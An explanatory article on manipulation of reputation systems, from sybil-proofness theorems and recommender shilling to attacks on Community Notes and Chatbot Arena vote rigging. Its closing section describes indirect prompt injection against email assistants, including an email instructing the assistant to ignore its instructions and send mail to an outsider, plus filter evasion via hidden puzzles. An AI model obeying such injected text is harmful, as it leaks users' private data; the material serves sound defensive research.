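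A limit on the attacker's share of accounts is almost meaningless when accounts are free, because the attacker can keep creating more. *Distributed Computing Column 43* notes that methods for coping with dishonest participants almost always require their share to be small, and that sybil attacks invalidate this requirement. Older systems were often closed. In an airline reservation system, for example, an administrator had to add each new machine, so an outsider could not create multiple identities.

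The seller in the first section needed 1,620 false ratings to reach 4.82 stars. The seller could get them more easily by using a program to open that many accounts than by bribing that many customers.

An operator can make accounts more expensive by requiring a phone number, a purchase or a deposit. But a deposit may not remove the advantage of having several identities. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) studies cryptocurrency networks in which participants put up money that the network can confiscate if they cheat, and use the same deposit to back several services. An attacker can keep some identities out of an attack or attack with several at once. The paper proves that no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both strategies.

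### Scores on a trust graph

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, asked whether a better formula for reputation scores could make false accounts useless. They represented a community as a trust graph, in which each user is a point and an arrow from user i to user j is labeled with t(i, j), the amount of trust i places in j. A reputation function takes the whole graph and gives every user a score.

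The attacker can create any number of accounts, decide whom they trust, and divide the trust that honest users give among them. But the attacker can't increase the total amount of that trust. The theory distinguishes two kinds of protection:

- A function is value-sybilproof if no such attack gives any of the attacker's accounts a higher score than the attacker had with one account.
- A function is rank-sybilproof if no such attack lets any of the attacker's accounts draw level with, or overtake, a user who was ahead of the attacker before.

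A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of trust and not on who the users are. If two users swap places in the trust graph, they swap scores, which sounds fair. PageRank is symmetric. It scores web pages by the links they receive, and links from high-scoring pages count for more. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) describes rankings of this type as an integral part of internet search.

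In one common version of PageRank, each page starts with 0.15 points and passes on 85 percent of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15. If its owner creates five false pages that link only to it, and links back to all five, its score rises to 2.84, compared with an average of about 1, even though no honest page links to any of the six. The attack works because each new page starts with points that it can pass on.

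Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, except those that always give everybody the same score and so leave nothing to gain. In any graph where a leader outranks the attacker, the attacker can create a false account for every user and give these accounts the same pattern of trust as the originals. The graph then has two identical halves, and swapping them changes nothing, so a symmetric function has to give the leader and the leader's double the same score. The attacker owns the double, and therefore now has an account that scores as high as the leader.

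Copying a whole network takes many accounts, but a stronger theorem shows that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof even if the attacker can add only one account. The theorem appears in Loiseau's lecture, which is based on the chapter *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011).

### Starting from someone trustworthy

The proof fails if the function treats one user as special, because the attacker's copy of that user is then not equivalent to the original. The special user might be a verified account that the operator chooses, or the person looking up the score. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such asymmetric functions are sybilproof. Traupman proposes a transformation of PageRank in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* that makes sybil attacks less effective, but considers full personalization of the scores necessary to stop them.

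The max-flow function treats each trust value as the capacity of a pipe. A user's score is the largest amount that could flow from the starting user to them. Suppose the starting user gives Ann and Ben a trust value of 3 each. Ann gives Cara 1.5 and the attacker 1. Ben gives Dan 1.8 and the attacker 1. The attacker gives Cara 1.

The trust flowing into the attacker is 2, so the attacker's score is 2. The attacker then creates five false accounts, and all six accounts declare a trust of 1,000 in each other. Any trust that reaches them must still come through the arrows from Ann and Ben, which carry 2 in total, so no account can score more than 2, however many accounts the attacker creates. Dividing Ann's and Ben's trust among the accounts doesn't help, because the total stays at 2. This argument works for any graph, so max-flow is value-sybilproof.

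It is not rank-sybilproof, because the attacker can still lower other people's scores. Cara scores 2.5, of which 1 arrives through the attacker. The attacker can cut off that flow by withdrawing the trust, or by moving it to a false account that nobody else trusts.

| User | Score with no false accounts | With five false accounts | After cutting off Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 |
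| Cara | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Attacker | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each false account | – | 2 | 2 |
| Dan | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Cara falls from third place to last, although none of the attacker's scores has risen. Dan's score doesn't change, but he drops from fifth place to tenth when the five false accounts appear. Neither definition rules out this crowding, since Dan was already behind the attacker. Crowding matters on a page that shows customers only the first ten sellers.

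PathRank, another asymmetric function, is both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof. It ranks users by the length of the shortest chain of trust from the starting user, where stronger trust makes a shorter step. If Cara is closer to the start than the attacker, her shortest chain can't run through the attacker, because it would then be longer than the attacker's own, so the attacker can't lengthen it. Dividing incoming trust among several accounts only makes the steps to them longer. But PathRank uses only the shortest chain, so a user with a single strong recommendation can outrank one with a hundred slightly weaker ones.

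These functions replace a limit on the number of accounts with a limit on the trust that honest users give the attacker. If the attacker persuades Dan to declare a trust of 1, the limit of 2 becomes 3. Honest newcomers have a max-flow score of zero, the same as a false account that nobody trusts, until someone connected to the starting user trusts them.

### Shilling a film recommender

The trust-graph model does not specify how a system finds out whether a rating was good. A recommender can check, because it predicts what a customer will like and the customer may later rate the item. Most early recommenders did not use these later ratings to judge the raters. They used collaborative filtering, which predicts a customer's taste from the ratings of similar customers.

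Lam and Riedl attacked two such algorithms on a copy of the MovieLens film site, with about a million ratings by 7,463 users. The user-user algorithm finds the 20 people most similar to the customer among those who have rated the film. It then predicts:

customer's average rating + weighted average of (neighbor's rating of the film − neighbor's average rating)

Suppose a customer's ratings average 3.5 stars, and the honest neighbors rated a film half a star below their own averages. The prediction is then 3.0 stars. If half the neighbors are instead false accounts that average 3.6 stars, count the same as honest ones and give the film 5 stars, the prediction rises to 3.95. For an obscure film, false accounts may make up most of the neighbors, because few honest people have rated it.

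The false accounts rated every film on the site. One type gave random ratings around the site's overall average, and the other gave ratings around each film's own average, which made those accounts more like real users' accounts. Both types gave the highest or lowest rating to 22 target films. The attacker needed only averages of the kind that MovieLens and other sites published, not individual users' ratings.

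Before the attack, a user's top 40 recommendations included an average of 0.57 target films. When 100 accounts of the better-informed type promoted the films, the average rose to about 11. With 25 accounts, it still rose more than tenfold. The 100 accounts were 1.3 percent of all users but supplied about a quarter of the ratings. The attacker's share therefore depends on what the operator counts, as it did with the long messages that poisoned SpamBayes.

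The item-item algorithm, which looks for similar films instead of similar people, resisted manipulation better. When attackers tried to promote the target films, the average top 40 still contained fewer than one of them. But the same number of false accounts could cut films' appearances by 71 percent when used to demote them.

An operator who monitored overall accuracy would probably have missed these attacks. No attack increased the average error by more than 0.023 stars, because the false ratings distorted predictions for only 22 of 3,404 films.

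In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*, Van Roy and Yan give theoretical and experimental evidence that common nearest-neighbor methods can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while two other classes of algorithm, which they call linear and asymptotically linear, are relatively robust.

### Making raters earn their influence

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, took a different approach, which they later summarized in the letter that mentions Digg. Instead of trying to recognize false accounts, they limit how much harm any account can do until it has proved useful. The method works on top of an ordinary recommender and deals with one customer at a time:

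1. The recommender makes an initial prediction for an item, and revises it as each rating comes in.
2. When the customer later rates the item, the system compares the prediction's error just before and just after each earlier rating. A rater who reduced the error earns credit, and one who increased it loses credit.
3. On the next item, the system scales back each rater's effect so that the worst possible outcome uses up no more than the rater's remaining credit.

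To have any effect at all, new accounts need some credit at the start. The operator chooses n, the number of false accounts to prepare for, and c, the total damage to tolerate, and gives each account c/n. Rater j's credit is then:

Bⱼ = c/n + Σ (error before j's rating − error after it)

The sum covers all earlier items, and j's next rating must not be able to increase the error by more than Bⱼ. Credit can therefore never fall below zero, so the harm an account does can exceed the good it does by at most c/n. The changes in error from successive ratings add up to the total change, so n false accounts can do at most n × c/n = c of net damage over all items. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. The guarantee requires some technical assumptions about the attack, but none about how many raters are honest.

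Suppose the system predicts the probability that a customer will like a film, and measures error as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the customer likes it and 0 if not. The error is then at most 1. A simple way to enforce the limit is to move the prediction only a fraction of the way toward the value the rating suggests. That fraction is Bⱼ, capped at 1. Moving a prediction by a fraction β of the full distance increases the squared error by at most β, so the rater can't lose more than the available credit.

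If the operator chooses n = 100 and c = 1, a new account starts with a credit of 0.01. At full strength, the newcomer's rating would change the current prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, but the limiter changes it to only 0.504. If the customer likes the film, the error falls from 0.250 to 0.246 and the newcomer's credit rises to 0.014. If the customer dislikes it, the error rises to 0.254 and the credit falls to 0.006.

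An attacker with 100 false accounts can increase the total error of this customer's predictions by at most 1, no matter how many films the accounts rate. That is the difference between a perfect prediction and a completely wrong one. But an attacker with 10,000 accounts could do up to 100 times as much damage unless the operator had planned for that many.

Resnick and Sami also showed that raters who want as much influence as possible do best by rating honestly, so the limits don't give anyone a new reason to lie.

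### What the bound on damage allows

The limiter restricts net damage, so an attacker can offset later harm by first providing accurate ratings. A publisher's accounts could rate other companies' books accurately for months, then use the influence they gained to promote the publisher's own. The customer's total error would stay within the bound, but the publisher would still get the sale. Resnick and Sami argue that limiting damage removes the incentive to attack. This holds for an attacker who wants to make the recommendations worse overall, but not for a seller who only wants to promote one product. Resnick and Sami accepted this risk deliberately, because a fixed limit on every item would also have restricted raters who had proved reliable.

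The bound also applies to each customer separately, or to a group that receives identical recommendations. If a million customers each receive their own recommendations, an attacker could cause damage of c to each of them. The system can measure a rating's effect only if the customer eventually rates the item, and people don't choose at random which items to rate. Resnick and Sami left it to later work to pool evidence from several customers and correct for this selection.

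They considered indirect damage the more serious gap. The limiter holds raters responsible for the immediate change in a prediction, but a false rating can also change how the recommender interprets later ratings. For example, it could make an honest person's later rating count in the wrong direction. Traders in financial markets can try something similar, but manipulating a recommender is easier because collaborative filtering follows a known formula, so the attacker can work out the effect in advance.

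### Why honest newcomers lose influence

The limiter treats an expert's first ratings with the same suspicion as an attacker's. Suppose an honest newcomer is right about every film, and each rating would improve the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 if it counted in full. The newcomer's credit grows by roughly 40 percent per film at first. With a tolerated damage of 1, the delay depends on how many false accounts the operator prepares for:

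| False accounts | Correct ratings needed before the next one counts in full | Reduction in squared error lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 43 | 9.1 |

Each hundredfold increase in the number of false accounts adds 14 ratings to the wait. This agrees with a general bound that Resnick and Sami proved in 2007, by which the information the limiter discards from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(n/c).

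In 2008 they proved that no (n, c)-robust recommender can avoid this loss. In the worst case, any such recommender must discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater. The two bounds differ by a constant factor, so a better design might reduce the loss, but it would still grow with the logarithm of the number of false accounts.

The proof uses an attacker whose accounts rate at random. Suppose 1,024 accounts each guess whether a customer will like a film. After ten films, on average one of them will have guessed right every time, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Its record looks the same as an expert's. If the operator gives full influence to anyone with ten correct ratings, this account will get it, though its next rating is still a random guess. With about a million accounts, on average one will rate 20 films in a row correctly. The operator then has to wait longer before trusting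 anyone, including real experts.

If an attacker can create unlimited false accounts (sybils), some will match any record an expert could build up. Resnick and Sami concluded that a recommender robust against unlimited sybils would have to discard all information from genuine raters, which would make it useless. The argument assumes that the operator can judge raters only by their ratings. Evidence that an attacker can't produce cheaply, such as a verified purchase, could let the operator plan for fewer sybils and trust newcomers sooner.

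### Guarantees for recommenders in 2026

The 2008 theorem covers every possible algorithm, so it applies to a recommender built in 2026 as much as to the nearest-neighbor methods of its time. An operator who wants an (n, c) guarantee and has only ratings to work with still has to discount newcomers, even with more computing power or a larger neural network.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a protocol for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. It lets honest users deal with each other reliably while limiting the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. The worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions and doesn't depend on the size of the community. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share a system. Because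 the limit applies to each malicious user, the total damage still depends on how many accounts an attacker can open.

An operator could also adapt Levine and Feizi's voting method by dividing the accounts among separately trained recommenders, which would vote on whether a film belongs in a customer's top 40. Every recommender could use that customer's own ratings. A false account could change only one vote, however many films it rated, so the accounts in Lam and Riedl's attack would gain nothing by rating the whole catalog.

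The operator would need at least 201 recommenders, all in agreement, to withstand 100 false accounts. Dividing the 7,463 MovieLens users into 201 groups would leave each recommender with about 37 people to learn from. A site with a hundred million users could form many more groups, but an attacker who can open accounts for free could also open more accounts. The operator could learn from the certificate how many false accounts a recommendation can withstand, but would still have to find out how many there were.

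## Community Notes and rankings of language models

Community Notes determines which corrections appear under posts on the social network X, and Chatbot Arena ranks language models by visitors' votes. Both turn strangers' ratings into public scores that some people would benefit from changing. A politician's supporters gain if a misleading note appears under an opponent's post, or if an accurate one disappears from a post by their own side. An AI company gains if its model climbs the ranking.

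### How Community Notes scores a note

In Community Notes, volunteers called contributors write short notes on X posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. According to X's help page, *About Community Notes on X*, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which uses the system's original name, describes the model behind this rule. Meta now uses a similar algorithm and has stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States.

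A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm tries to explain each one as a sum of four terms:

rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

The baseline μ is the same for every rating. The rater's term iᵤ is high for people who call most notes helpful, and the note's term iₙ is high for notes that raters like regardless of viewpoint. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The algorithm infers all these values from the ratings alone, choosing the ones that fit best, with a penalty on large values. In practice, the scale usually matches political orientation.

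X shows a note if its own term passes a threshold, normally 0.40. The note's factor also has to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose all raters have a factor of either −0.5 or 0.5, and the baseline and every rater's term are each 0.17. Subtracting the baseline and the rater's term leaves a remainder of 0.66 for a "helpful" rating and −0.34 for a "not helpful" one. Fitting the note's terms to these remainders amounts to drawing a straight line on a graph, with the rater's factor on the horizontal axis and the remainder on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's factor, and its height where the rater's factor is zero is the note's own term.

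If 90 raters at 0.5 call the note helpful and 10 at −0.5 call it unhelpful, the line runs from −0.34 at −0.5 to 0.66 at 0.5. Its slope is 1, and its height at zero, which is the note's own term, is 0.16. The note stays hidden although 90 percent of raters liked it, because the viewpoint factors account for their support. If six of the ten opponents change their rating to "helpful", the average remainder among the ten rises to 0.26. The slope falls to 0.4, the note's own term rises to 0.46, and X shows the note.

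This calculation leaves out the penalties, which matter most when only one side has rated the note. With 90 "helpful" ratings at 0.5 and none at −0.5, many lines fit equally well. If the penalty on the note's own term is five times the penalty on its factor, the best choice sets the note's own term to about 0.29 and attributes the rest of the note's support to viewpoint.

### Manufacturing agreement between two sides

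In the example, six ratings from the other side did what 90 from one side could not. An attacker therefore needs accounts that appear to hold opposing views, which the algorithm infers only from their past ratings.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Gaming Consensus* how an attacker could exploit this. Four of them work on Community Notes at X, which publishes the algorithm's code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. An attacker therefore has the knowledge that Kerckhoffs's principle assumes.

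The attack has two stages. Each account first builds a rating history that fits a chosen viewpoint, and then all the accounts rate the target note as helpful. Selvam and colleagues simulated the first stage using X's data up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings. They trained a small neural network to predict a note's two terms from its text. Then 100 simulated accounts each rated 100 existing notes as someone with the chosen viewpoint would. The accounts ended up spread across the scale from −0.4 to 0.4.

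For the second stage, they derived a formula for how much one extra rating changes a note's own term if the raters' terms stay fixed. They added the most effective rating, recalculated, and repeated until the note passed 0.40. The table gives the share of recent notes that needed fewer than ten added ratings:

| Note's own term before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
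|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all hidden notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7 percent requires more extreme accounts than the simulated attacker managed to create. With the range it did reach, the figure is 7.0 percent. However, the simulation adds the best rating at each step, so it may overestimate how many ratings some notes need. The same method can push a displayed note below the threshold, and many notes needed only a handful of ratings for that too.

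The formula also shows that the model is flawed, because an "unhelpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose 90 raters at −0.5 call a note helpful, and one at −1 calls it unhelpful. Without penalties, the line passes through −0.34 at −1 and 0.66 at −0.5, so it reaches 1.66 at zero. If the last rater had also said "helpful", the value at zero would have stayed at 0.66. Selvam and colleagues proved that this reversal can occur only when the existing raters are close together and the new one is farther out on the same side. They expect such cases to be rare, but an attacker can sometimes promote a note by voting against it, so the score is not monotonic, unlike the malware detectors described earlier.

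This covers the first three of Kloft and Laskov's steps. The formula is exact and the search shows that the core model is vulnerable, but the analysis gives no upper bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

### What the attack costs and how X responded

To rate notes, a contributor needs an account at least six months old and a phone number verified with a trusted carrier. Selvam and colleagues estimate that the phone number costs $3 a month and each rating takes $0.05 worth of somebody's time. Ten accounts that each cast one vote therefore cost $30.50, including one month of phone service. If the attacker had to pay for the numbers for all six months, the accounts would cost $180, although the attacker could then use them to rate more than one note.

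Reusing accounts makes them easier to detect. X looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, and can drop their ratings. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. Another rule requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but this attacker already has accounts on both sides, so the rule hardly hinders the attack.

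X added another defense because of the study. Contributors can normally choose which notes to rate, so an attacker can send every account to the same note. X now also calculates a second score from only the ratings it requested, and keeps a note hidden if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1 percent of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts for ten of them to be asked. At $3 per account, that would raise the cost of the attack to about $3,000.

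Random selection also restores a constraint that proofs need, by limiting the attacker's expected share of the requested ratings. If everyone is equally likely to answer, an attacker with one account in a thousand would supply, on average, about one in a thousand of the requested ratings on any note. Nobody has yet used this to prove a bound for Community Notes. Selvam and colleagues measured their attack against the core model alone, so their figures don't show how many ratings an attacker would need to get past all of X's safeguards.

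X also waits at least 30 minutes before showing a new note, according to its documentation as amended in March 2025. The delay can last up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its status. That model's inputs include sudden bursts of ratings. The extra time lets honest ratings arrive, but the final decision still depends on the core model.

### Suppressing helpful notes

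Attackers can also try to keep accurate notes hidden. Truong, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). They simulated the raters because nobody knows which real raters are honest or which real notes deserve to appear. They ran X's published algorithm on about 1.8 million ratings that 10,750 simulated raters gave to 20,000 invented notes.

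When about 12 percent of raters always marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, the only notes published were unhelpful. The algorithm filters out people whose ratings often disagree with the final result, and this removed most of these raters while they were few. At around 12 percent, they began to change the results, so their ratings no longer disagreed with the results often enough to be filtered out.

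Coordinated raters who attacked only one side's notes needed to make up about 20 percent of all raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's helpful notes were unaffected. When honest raters were polarized or rated mainly notes from one side, coordinated raters making up as few as 5 percent of the total could suppress 90 percent of the notes they targeted.

These percentages describe simulated populations. X's data from June 2025 include about 1.15 million raters, so 12 percent would be about 138,000 people. But an attacker who cares about one post needs only a large enough share of the people who rate its note, who may number a few dozen. The two studies therefore address different questions, and Selvam and colleagues describe their work as complementing the simulation.

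People have already organized campaigns against individual notes. The Tow Center, a journalism research group writing in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note became visible after about three hours. The account behind the story then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its channel on Telegram, a messaging service, to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its visible status. The Tow Center found at least twenty other times when this channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes.

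The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, since a note gets more ratings once it is visible and can lose its status for that reason alone. Still, the case shows a weakness in the rules on phone numbers and account age. They make false identities harder to create, but they don't stop a popular channel from recruiting real people whose accounts meet every requirement.

### Earned influence and its side effects

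Contributors also have to earn the right to write notes. In 2022 Twitter (now X) announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact score of zero and could write notes once it reached five. The score rises when someone's ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. Newcomers must prove themselves, as they must under Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, but here they do so by matching the group's verdict, and the rule sets no bound on the damage they can do. It also wouldn't stop Selvam's attacker, who only has to rate notes.

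Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found signs that the rule encourages people to vote with the majority. After it took effect, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Among 1,202 contributors active both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and the ratings their viewpoints predicted fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else.

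These changes could mean that contributors were conforming or that they were becoming fairer to the other side. The platform also relaxed its standard for helpful notes at about the same time. The move away from controversial notes fits conformity better, but the data are inconclusive.

The same paper proves that if everyone rates honestly, the model's estimate of a note's own term approaches its true value as the numbers of raters and notes grow, even when opinions are noisy. The proof assumes that who rates which note is random, but contributors choose many of the notes they rate. Attackers also don't rate honestly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any protection against manipulation.

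Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well, whether or not they agree with the majority. In tests on X's data, this reduced the average prediction error by 5.7 percent. But this weighting could also help Selvam's attacker, whose accounts build their histories by giving the ratings the model predicts.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, make the related objection that any method that uses consistency as a measure of quality will rate a predictable partisan as reliable. They instead estimate how closely each person's ratings follow the quality of notes after accounting for viewpoint, and multiply the note's own term by that estimate. Someone whose ratings are unrelated to quality then has almost no influence on the score.

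They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, the method matched the standard model's accuracy with 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings. When the researchers added simulated coordinated raters, the scores of targeted notes moved much less than under the standard model. Their theoretical argument covers simple attacks, but an attacker who first rates hundreds of notes sensibly might gain a high weight and then use it on one target, as under the influence limiter.

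### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, and its operator is now called LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors now use the resulting scores to judge billions of dollars of spending.

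The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into scores. Each model has a rating R, and the probability that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)]

The 400 comes from the Elo scale used in chess. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a model rated 100 points higher than its opponent has a 64 percent chance. The operator chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely.

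Suppose a ranking has only two models, and A wins 510 of 1,000 contests while B wins 490. A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(510/490), or about 7 points, and an attacker can put B ahead by adding 21 votes for it. Even without an attack, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so close places at the top of a ranking can depend on a few dozen votes.

The attacker's gain in this small case is bounded in a similar way to the seller's star rating. Suppose honest voters split evenly and false votes make up at most a fraction ν of all votes. The best attack is to vote for the same model every time, which gives that model a lead of at most 400 × log₁₀[(1 + ν)/(1 − ν)] points. For ν = 2 percent, that is about 7 points. A real ranking is harder to analyze because each vote can affect the ratings of many models.

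### Rigging the votes

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names to stop people from voting for a favorite. Min et al. (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, studied attackers who can recognize a model from its answers, for example by training a classifier on samples of its writing or by looking for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. A company that wants to promote its own model can add the watermark itself.

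Voting only when the favored model appears is slow. With more than 190 models on the site, any given model appears in about 1 percent of contests, so an attacker would need about 50,000 contests to cast 500 useful votes. Min et al. found that the attacker can also use the other contests. If the favored model, B, is just behind A, a vote for C against A lowers A's rating and may move B up a place. A vote for a model that B has often beaten also helps, because B's old wins then count for more.

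In experiments on about 1.7 million past votes, this strategy improved a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes. Even 900 votes would be about 0.05 percent of the total. Selvam and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Huang, Nasr and others, as evidence that strategic voting can raise a model's rank.

Min et al. simulated the attack on recorded votes rather than on the live site, where the operator might notice the pattern. The simulation does not establish an upper limit on the attacker's gain. Min et al. tried several defenses but concluded that preventing vote rigging needs continued work.

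Requiring visitors to log in and limiting how often each account can vote would make the attack harder. With a limit of 20 votes per account, an attacker needs 25 accounts to cast 500 votes, which is little protection if accounts are easy to get. A minimum account age of six months, like X's, would make attackers plan further ahead, but it would also turn away most of the casual visitors whose opinions the site wants.

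### Publishing the best of many private tests

A company can also gain an advantage even when every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. The highest number the study found was 27 private versions, tested by one company. According to the AI company Cohere, whose research group took part in the study, the researchers analyzed 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Cohere also develops its own language models.

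A rough calculation shows how much choosing the best score can inflate a rating. If a version takes part in 1,000 contests against equally good opponents whose ratings are known, chance alone gives its rating a standard error of about 11 points. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions. The best score among them will be too high by about two standard errors, or 22 points, on average. That is three times the gap that 21 false votes closed in the earlier example, and no limit on accounts or votes would prevent it.

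According to a summary of the paper, selective publication violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that the recorded contests are a fair sample. An operator could remove the part of the score that is due to luck by discarding the test votes and rating the published version only on new ones. The company would still benefit from learning which version Arena's voters prefer. That version may really be better, or it may only answer in a style that does well on this site. Cohere says that private testing and the larger number of contests some models receive lead to models that fit the Arena too closely.

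In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers for their feedback and said it planned to improve the ranking as a result of its discussions with them.

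## Email assistants built on language models

An email assistant uses a large language model to read a user's mail and answer questions about it. It may also send messages, book meetings or make payments. If it misjudges a message, it may send the user's private mail to a stranger, which is a more serious mistake than a spam filter putting a message in the wrong folder.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in an email as a command. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Researchers call this attack indirect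 prompt injection. It is a form of evasion and, unlike the planted backdoors described earlier, requires no access to the training data.

In June 2025 Microsoft registered a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for its office software. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), states that injected commands let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact as total and judged that attackers could automate the attack. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft patched the flaw and said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

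### Detection rates for learned filters

An operator can train a filter to recognize injected instructions and report how many it catches. Many such reports use AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, which are language models that can call software tools. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, and 35 goals for an attacker who plants text in the data.

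*CT0* (2026) tested several guards on 32 of these tasks with two fixed attacks. Without a guard, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when nobody attacked it. One guard cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. Another let 2 attacks through, and the agent still completed 22 tasks. A guard that only matched fixed patterns of text had the best detection rate, stopping all 64 attacks, but it is also the easiest to evade, because an attacker could probably get past it by rewording the instruction.

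*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Why a fast filter can fail

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter much faster than the model can recognize every harmful prompt. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel.

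The best-known puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, which is the product of two secret primes. The solution is:

s = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. If the primes are 7 and 11, n is 77. Squaring 2 ten times, and keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who knows the primes can divide this exponent by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16 directly. The proof assumes that when the primes are very large, nobody can find the solution quickly without knowing them.

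The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction using the solution to a puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in an innocent-looking prompt. A program that generates text normally picks each word at random from several likely ones. The attacker instead uses the bits of the puzzle and the encrypted instruction to make these choices. For example, if a message is equally likely to start with "Hi" or "Hello", "Hi" can stand for 0 and "Hello" for 1. The language model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter that can't spend as much time on the puzzle as the model can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

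The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that any commercial assistant works this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The result also holds only if innocent prompts vary enough to hide the bits and the filter lacks full access to the model's internal workings. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that uses as much computing as the model, but the operator would then need a reason to trust the filter.

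Ball and colleagues also proved a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. The result concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge. They note that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. An operator can easily check whether an email is going to an address the user supplied, and so can restrict what an assistant does without recognizing malicious text.

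### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, restricts what an assistant can do. It uses two language models, following a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. A conventional program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works.

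Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize the three latest emails about Project X and send the summary to a manager. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps:

1. Fetch the three latest emails that mention Project X, and store them as *emails*.
2. Ask the quarantined model to summarize *emails*, and store its answer as *summary*.
3. Send *summary* to the manager's address.

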